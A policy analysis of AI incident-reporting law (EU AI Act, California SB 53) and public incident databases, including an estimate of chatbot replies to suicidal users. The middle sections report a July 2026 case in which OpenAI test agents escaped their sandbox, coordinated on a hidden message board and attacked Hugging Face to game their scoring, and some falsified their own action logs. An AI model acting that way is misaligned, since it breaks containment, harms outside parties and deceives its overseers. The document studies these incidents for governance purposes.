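Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (January 2026) criticised the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* for assuming that each incident involves one system failing on one occasion. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is concerned with how AI systems interact. They want the guidance to explicitly include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harms. One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents.

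The draft partly addresses this objection. Discrimination and loss of privacy can both qualify, though neither is physical. The examples about postcodes and surnames describe patterns across many decisions, which is a kind of cumulative harm. Indirect causation allows for long chains of events, and a but-for test does not require a harm to have only one cause. If prices would not have risen without a particular algorithm, that algorithm was a cause even though others were too.

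But the test works badly when a harm has many small causes. Suppose a thousand systems each contribute slightly to a harm that any 900 of them would have been enough to produce. If any one system were removed, the harm would still occur, so none of them passes the test. The words "in its concrete form" might help a little, because the harm would have been slightly different if any one system had been absent, but an authority could hardly demand a thousand reports on that basis.

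The fuel example also has problems that guidance cannot fix. Setting petrol prices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and paying somewhat more for petrol is not obviously one of the four kinds of harm. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk either, so its provider would not have to report under Article 73 even if a user became seriously ill. The Commission can interpret the Act broadly, but only lawmakers can add to it. Fernández Ashman and her colleagues seem to recognise this, since they end by supporting a campaign to amend Article 73.

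The point about outside reporters seems stronger. The Act allows people to complain to authorities about suspected infringements, but someone who has been harmed may not suspect one. A broader definition of harm would achieve little if the only people obliged to report the harm couldn't observe it.

Broadening the definition would also make it harder to apply consistently. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how anyone can uniformly assess when an incident becomes serious, and that problem exists even for the current four limbs. Two providers who found the same two-point gap in approvals could reasonably disagree about whether to report it, and they would disagree more often about a decline in public trust.

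### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) sets a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. It applies to models "with systemic risk", by which the Act means large-scale risks that come from a model's advanced capabilities. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The law firm group act legal notes that the Commission has published a separate reporting template for these providers, and that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

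This duty, unlike the one in Article 73, is already in use. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Article 55 sets no deadlines in days. Those come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Code uses the same periods of 2, 10 and 15 days for roughly the same harms, and adds a 5-day period for serious cybersecurity breaches.

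The Code also requires its signatories to assess risks before anything has happened, so it combines hazard-based and incident-based rules. It names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
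- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could in principle decide that emotional dependence on its chatbot is one of these risks, but the Code does not require it to, and doing so would create extra work for the company.

Harmful manipulation is the closest of the four named risks to slow harm. The Code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly highlights influence over several turns of conversation that people cannot reasonably detect. Such influence need not involve any one harmful event. A company could test for gradual manipulation by measuring how a person's opinions shift over a month of conversations.

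The word "strategic" limits the Code's description because it suggests that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. A government that used a model to change voters' minds over a year would fit the description well. The assistant that Li and colleagues imagine, which gradually confirms a user's belief that other people cannot be trusted, fits it poorly because nobody is trying to isolate the user. A company that trained its model to keep people talking arguably had a strategy, but isolation would be a side effect. Ordinary reliance on a chatbot fits the description even less well.

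The Code's general criteria for systemic risk give weight to risks that compound or are hard to reverse, as slow harms often are, but also to risks that materialise quickly. Even when a company assesses gradual manipulation, its duty to report is narrower than its duty to assess. If its tests showed that a model could slowly change people's beliefs, the company would have to address that risk under the Code. But it would have to report a serious incident only once the manipulation had led to one of the listed harms, such as a serious psychological illness, and someone had traced that harm to the model.

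## California's reporting threshold and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable and expensive models, is aimed at sudden catastrophes, so a sudden event is a fair test of it. In July 2026, about six months after the law took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. State officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

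### What California requires developers to report

The law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

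- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

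The deception category does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. It is the only one of the four categories that can apply before anyone is harmed.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

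The single-incident wording most naturally applies to the injuries as well as the property damage, and SB 53 does not define "incident". Suppose AI agents acting without oversight stole $200 from each of six million people, or $1.2 billion in all. A regulator could reasonably call this a single incident if the thefts happened over one weekend through one flaw in a payment system. But if they happened over three years through many different tricks, the developer could argue that there had been many incidents, none of them near a billion dollars. On that reading, losses from separate incidents cannot be added together to reach the threshold.

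Most slow harms would fall outside the definition even without those words. If 60 people died over a year after following bad medical advice from one model, their deaths would not count, both because they were separate events and because the model had done none of the three things on the list. Damage to people's rights or relationships does not count either. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not use the definition of catastrophic risk and require only a single injury, but they cover just those two causes.

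SB 53 also requires some developers to report whether or not an incident has occurred. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But because these assessments concern catastrophic risk, the single-incident requirement applies to them too.

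The legislature chose this narrow scope. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers changed its successor by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

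New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An earlier version of the New York law had its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition, which the Illinois law also uses. An event that falls outside that definition will therefore usually fall outside all three laws.

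### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

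The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

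METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving their tasks. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they were trying to get round.

The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside the company's network. Its staff linked this to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

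The break-in suits incident reporting far better than growing reliance on a chatbot does. It lasted a few days and had a named victim, the agents plainly departed from what OpenAI had asked them to do, and investigators could trace the causes in the agents' records. OpenAI was also able to report the break-in, and the only doubt was whether it was required to do so.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

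Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through that category's requirements in the week or so after OpenAI's announcement and found each of them uncertain.

To meet the threshold, the agents had to have deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have, but there was no public information yet on whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later reported that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. This makes deception more plausible, though the agents were mainly trying to mislead the test's scoring system, and lawyers could argue about whether that system was one of OpenAI's "controls".

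The exemption for evaluations is also open to interpretation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. The text seems to support them, because the law exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking.

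They considered the last requirement the hardest to meet. The event had to demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and a break-in with no injuries and limited financial loss is far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the other hand, a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the three things on SB 53's list, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Still, a company's lawyers would have good grounds for advising that the incident did not qualify.

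State officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later explained that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible for ordinary incidents, in which someone attacks the company, but in this case the company's own models carried out the attack.

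Arnold and Llerena make the broader criticism that, to know whether an event is reportable, someone must first establish whether the model was deceptive and whether the event indicates greater danger, even though a report should help the authorities answer those questions. If OpenAI had filed a report, the form would have required only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's voluntary account contained far more. The public would not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

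In Europe, where providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the break-in was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, since the break-in caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. European Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

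Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI let METR's investigators spend six days on its premises and gave them more than a thousand unedited records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR praised this access and took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Outsiders seem very unlikely to learn as much from an official report under SB 53.

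OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that the report noted any important removals. METR also acknowledged that it worried harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

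The excluded period matters because it included a warning. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff who responded did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They fixed the faults they knew about, which also cleared the message board, and the company resumed testing. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Aviation safety staff would probably have considered the May observations worth circulating. A legal duty to report near misses might have got the news to the right people, but only if the team had recognised what it had seen.

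Companies were also slow to disclose other incidents. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, voluntary disclosure covered about a third of the incidents. Xinhua reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which protects rights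 shared by a community. Neither claim requires 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet tested the allegations. But the state had to open an investigation and issue a subpoena in September to get information that it might have received in July under a broader reporting duty.

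### Proposals for better reporting

The most systematic proposal came in September from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* has seven recommendations for governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
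4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reporting near misses would probably make the most difference in California, because it would remove the need to prove a catastrophic risk. Independent investigations would stop a company from deciding which weeks to leave out. Covering internal use would change less, at least on paper, because SB 53 already applies to unreleased models and its reporting form includes a question about internal use.

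The safe harbour is more contentious. Joseph Hoefer, a technology policy commentator, welcomes the spread of reporting in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), but points out that a candid report would show what a company knew and when, which would also help someone suing it. An expert quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) similarly warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports. After California's lawsuit, companies have more reason to worry that their reports could be used against them. But an overly generous safe harbour would protect a developer that had ignored repeated warnings. Aviation deals with this by excluding accidents and crimes from its leniency.

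The federal government acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. But Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such events.

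The same month, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents, as Hoefer describes. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

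The break-in at Hugging Face would easily meet this definition, which requires neither an injury nor deception. OpenAI's unauthorised message board in May might well have met it too. But a rule requiring companies to disclose incidents promptly can't help until they notice one. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about it.

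OpenAI has also asked California to toughen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover agents that tampered only with their own developer's systems, which the federal definition includes.

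All these proposals concentrate on large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is too narrow. A threshold based on computing power is a poor measure of an agent's danger, which also depends on how independently the agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. And a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer see what the model does. They therefore want to extend reporting duties along the whole supply chain and build infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm.

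Their proposal would be harder to administer, since thousands of businesses use agents and few employ anyone who could analyse an incident. But it addresses a weakness in the three state laws, under which a small company with a cheap model could cause the same break-in and have no duty to report it.

### A lower threshold for events

These reforms change how serious an event must be to require a report, who has to report it, and what happens afterwards. They would have made a considerable difference to the Hugging Face case, but they still cover only events. A near miss is an event that almost led to an incident, and a control incident begins when an agent does something nobody told it to do. If a million people slowly come to rely on a chatbot that does exactly what they ask, neither has happened, and lowering the threshold further would not get that reliance reported.

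Arnold and Llerena propose somewhat broader reporting. They suggest that reporting should depend on whether information would change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk, and that developers should report periodically on models they have not released. A periodic report could in principle describe a trend, such as users gradually deferring to a model more often, but their own examples are unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

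Supporters of the focus on catastrophic events have a good reply: such events leave no time to correct course. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, and it was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. With more capable agents and a more important target, the damage could have been done by then. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." A harm that takes ten years to develop at least gives people time to notice it, argue about it and change the rules. If a regulator has only a few people who understand these models, it makes sense for them to work on break-ins first.

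This is a strong argument about priorities, but it does not support SB 53 as it stands. If there is no time to correct course after a catastrophe, a law should collect warnings beforehand, but three of California's four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The argument also depends on people using the extra time a slow harm allows. They can do so only if someone measures the harm as it develops, and no reporting duty in SB 53 requires a developer to do that.

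## Public incident databases and the count of chatbot conversations about suicide

A volunteer or a computer program adds an entry to a public incident database when the press reports that an AI system did harm, whether or not any company had a legal duty to report it. These databases could therefore fill some of the gaps that European and American laws leave. However, they are good evidence that a kind of harm exists, but poor evidence of how common it is or whether it is growing. Chatbots' replies to people thinking about suicide are a good test of this, because researchers have counted bad replies in two databases and also estimated their number from usage figures. The lowest count for 2025 was four bad replies, while the estimate for that year was four million.

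### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit articles about AI systems that did harm. Most volunteers come across these articles by chance, though some run searches or keyword alerts. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

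A few people do most of this work. Richards and colleagues, who studied the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, found that most contributors had submitted a single report while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors. One described searching for more articles about an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out, so the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor guide to how much attention it received. Contributors' interests can also affect which incidents are included. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by its sound, and Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors submitted many of those reports.

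The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to compile its entries. A news platform groups articles that seem to be about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

Some of that difference comes from double counting. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an article about a lawsuit as a new incident if the article appears months after the death that led to the suit. The monitor also includes articles about general trends, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives. They still think either database gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many cases go unreported.

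### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. One of their examples of a harm that seldom gets through is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Any of the six filters could keep this harm out of the database.

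1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable. Each applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise that an AI system was responsible. A refused applicant may blame their own income or an unhelpful bank clerk.
3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. The bank may replace the model and delete the old scores.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has no reason to publicise the problem, and no applicant can afford to sue.
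5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Volunteers who read mostly English-language news could easily miss a story in a local paper.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. An editor looking for distinct incidents might reject an article about a general pattern of refusals.

A fatal crash involving a driverless car passes all six easily. So does a shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media and draws a statement from the company. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court and harms that academics discover through surveys fall in between.

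The pass rates of the filters multiply, so modest differences at each filter produce a large difference in what reaches the database. As a made-up example, if 90% of crashes and 50% of unfair credit refusals pass each of six filters, just over half of the crashes reach the database, but only about one in 64 of the refusals do. An analyst who compared the two totals would overestimate how common crashes are relative to unfair refusals by a factor of 34.

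Companies that test driverless cars in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, which allows a rare check on how well an incident database tracks real events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the driverless car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database gained at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.199.

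The comparison is imperfect, because the database includes a few crashes outside California and newspapers have little reason to report a scraped bumper. But databases should be unusually good at recording this kind of harm, and this one was little better than guessing for working out when California's driverless cars were crashing most.

### What researchers have learned from the entries

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and found 499 incidents involving generative AI. They assigned up to two harms to each incident. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

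Impersonation and identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation with 95. Over-reliance, addiction and job loss had one case each, which is almost no evidence of how often people become dependent on AI or lose their jobs to it. Li and colleagues warn that harms that accumulate without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either source. They also chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of a slower harm. But when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed that harm had occurred. For instance, after a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

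Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). They conclude that users enjoy most of the benefits of generative AI while other people bear most of the harm. This finding may partly reflect which harms the databases record. Li and colleagues say that weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation may mainly affect users, and the databases seldom include harms of this kind. A regulator who relied on this finding alone might protect bystanders but do too little for users.

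The study of children by Jiao and colleagues is larger and draws mostly on a different source, the OECD's monitor, which supplied 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents. Another 141 came from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, the researchers recorded a harm to an individual child, a wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved.

Two members of the team coded the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements. Their initial agreement on a random sample of 150, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, researchers want more than 0.80 before they draw firm conclusions, and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. The coders agreed less about whether to flag a harm as a plausible worst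 case instead of a confirmed one, scoring 0.58 on a similar scale. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional.

They found 475 incidents that mainly harmed a child's dignity or social identity and 409 that mainly did psychological harm. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation made up 447 cases, a third of the total. The main failure was in how people deployed or governed the system in 779 incidents, and in the system's own behaviour in 196. Even if the exact split is uncertain, the gap is large enough to support their main argument that developers can't anticipate most of these harms by testing a model on its own.

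The databases do include some gradual harms. The study includes 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, whereas Li and colleagues found one. Some of the difference is probably due to the OECD's monitor, which includes articles about trends. A gradual harm can also enter a database when it ends in a sudden event. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, and they point out that this could have happened without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. They coded the harm as loss of life. If the boy had become isolated and unhappy but survived, his case might well not have been recorded.

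They acknowledge that the study probably under-counts dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems, because these build up in private. Its ranking therefore does not show that sexualised images do more harm than dependency does. Every account also comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company rather than directly from a child.

Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database is more valuable as a record of how people respond to AI harms than as a source of technical lessons. Since 2023 its editors have marked articles that contain a response from the company responsible. Of 163 articles with this mark, only five contained an official response that a company had volunteered. Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or politicians.

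A response was more likely when nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system than when one known organisation had done both. Incidents with one known organisation made up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with a response, while those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response. Most of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the police could not recover any of the pictures, but parents organised, a 14-year-old victim lobbied in Washington, and state politicians promised a new law. Richards and colleagues think that people demanded action partly because the victims had no other recourse.

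These percentages are rough because only 48 incidents had any response, but they suggest that public pressure depends on a story with a victim and an outrage. Harms that people have not yet noticed cause no controversy for the editors to record.

### Counting conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to start with a precise "monitoring question" rather than a collection of incidents. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event and T is the timeframe. S and O together define the exposure.

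Their main example is the number of conversations each year in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. We can call these undesired conversations, after OpenAI's term for replies that fall short of its standards.

The researchers first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. For 2024, the model found two matching entries, both about individual suicides, and counted two harms. For 2025, it found 12 entries but estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, at least 5,000 times the 2024 count.

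Almost all of the increase came from two of the 12 entries, and nothing in the world had changed by that much. Both were composite narratives. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. That figure did not count bad replies, since a user can express suicidal thoughts and receive a good reply. The other concerned an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A third composite narrative concerned a warning from the American Psychological Association. Of the remaining nine entries, six were about individuals and three were about safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad replies.

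The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Since neither database could give a realistic total, Mengesha and colleagues built one from usage figures. The main steps were as follows.

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
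2. They assumed that 18% of these users were American, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. For January 2024, 18% of 140 million is about 25 million. If ChatGPT had about 75% of the market, the total was about 34 million. By December 2025 it was 243 million.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations contained explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
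4. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were undesired: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of a new model, GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to it.

The results appear below beside the database counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, harms counted | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
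| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, harms after cleaning | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated undesired conversations (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired share (harm per unit of exposure) | 60% | 33% |

The number of undesired conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, while relevant conversations of all kinds tripled. The undesired share was 2.4/4, or 60%, in 2024 and 4/12, or 33%, in 2025. Dividing 33% by 60% gives about 0.56, so the harm per conversation fell by a little under half. (The paper prints this last calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, although its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

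The same estimate therefore supports both "chatbots became safer" and "chatbots did more harm". If the replies had not improved, 12 million conversations would have produced about 7.2 million undesired replies. If the replies had improved but use had not grown, the total would have fallen to about 1.3 million. A developer might reasonably stress that each conversation became safer, but a public health official planning crisis services would care more about the total.

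The annual totals also do not show when the trend reversed. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, there were roughly 150,000 a week by July, just before the first improvement. By December there were about 29,000, slightly fewer than in January 2024, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. About four-fifths of the undesired conversations in 2025 would have occurred in the first seven months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period. An official who read only the annual figures might think the problem was still growing when it had already shrunk.

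### What the estimate assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' products. This assumption became more important over the two years, because ChatGPT's share of use fell to around 60%. Google had not published a comparable figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user says. Most of the well-publicised deaths in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers, so an average across all users may be least accurate for the people at greatest risk.

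The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved when OpenAI updated its own. If the undesired share for the others instead stayed at 60% throughout, a rough recalculation gives a little over 5 million undesired conversations in 2025, and the overall undesired share falls only to about 44%. Both trends keep the same direction, but the improvement is much smaller.

The failure rates are also uncertain. They come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably both too high, perhaps by a lot. If the true rates were a tenth as high in every month, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the trend would be the same. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more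 than totals because an error that inflates every month by the same factor cancels out when an analyst divides one year's total by another's.

But the error may not have stayed constant. OpenAI says that in real use, undesired replies fell by an estimated 65% between the August version of GPT-5 and the October update, which fits the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. The earlier and larger drop, from 60% to 20%, has weaker support. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The estimate assumes a fall of 87% over the same interval. If the clinicians' figure is closer to the truth, there were more than 4 million undesired conversations in 2025. The clinicians' judgements matched one another 71% to 77% of the time across the kinds of sensitive conversation.

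Several smaller assumptions also matter:

- OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, in October 2025, and the estimate applies it to every week of both years.
- The figure covers ChatGPT's users everywhere, and Americans may differ.
- It counts people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the monitoring question covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a broader group.
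- It counts users, but one user may have several such conversations in a week, and a conversation that continues into another week may count twice.
- OpenAI's detection system produces false positives, and the company says its estimates may change materially.

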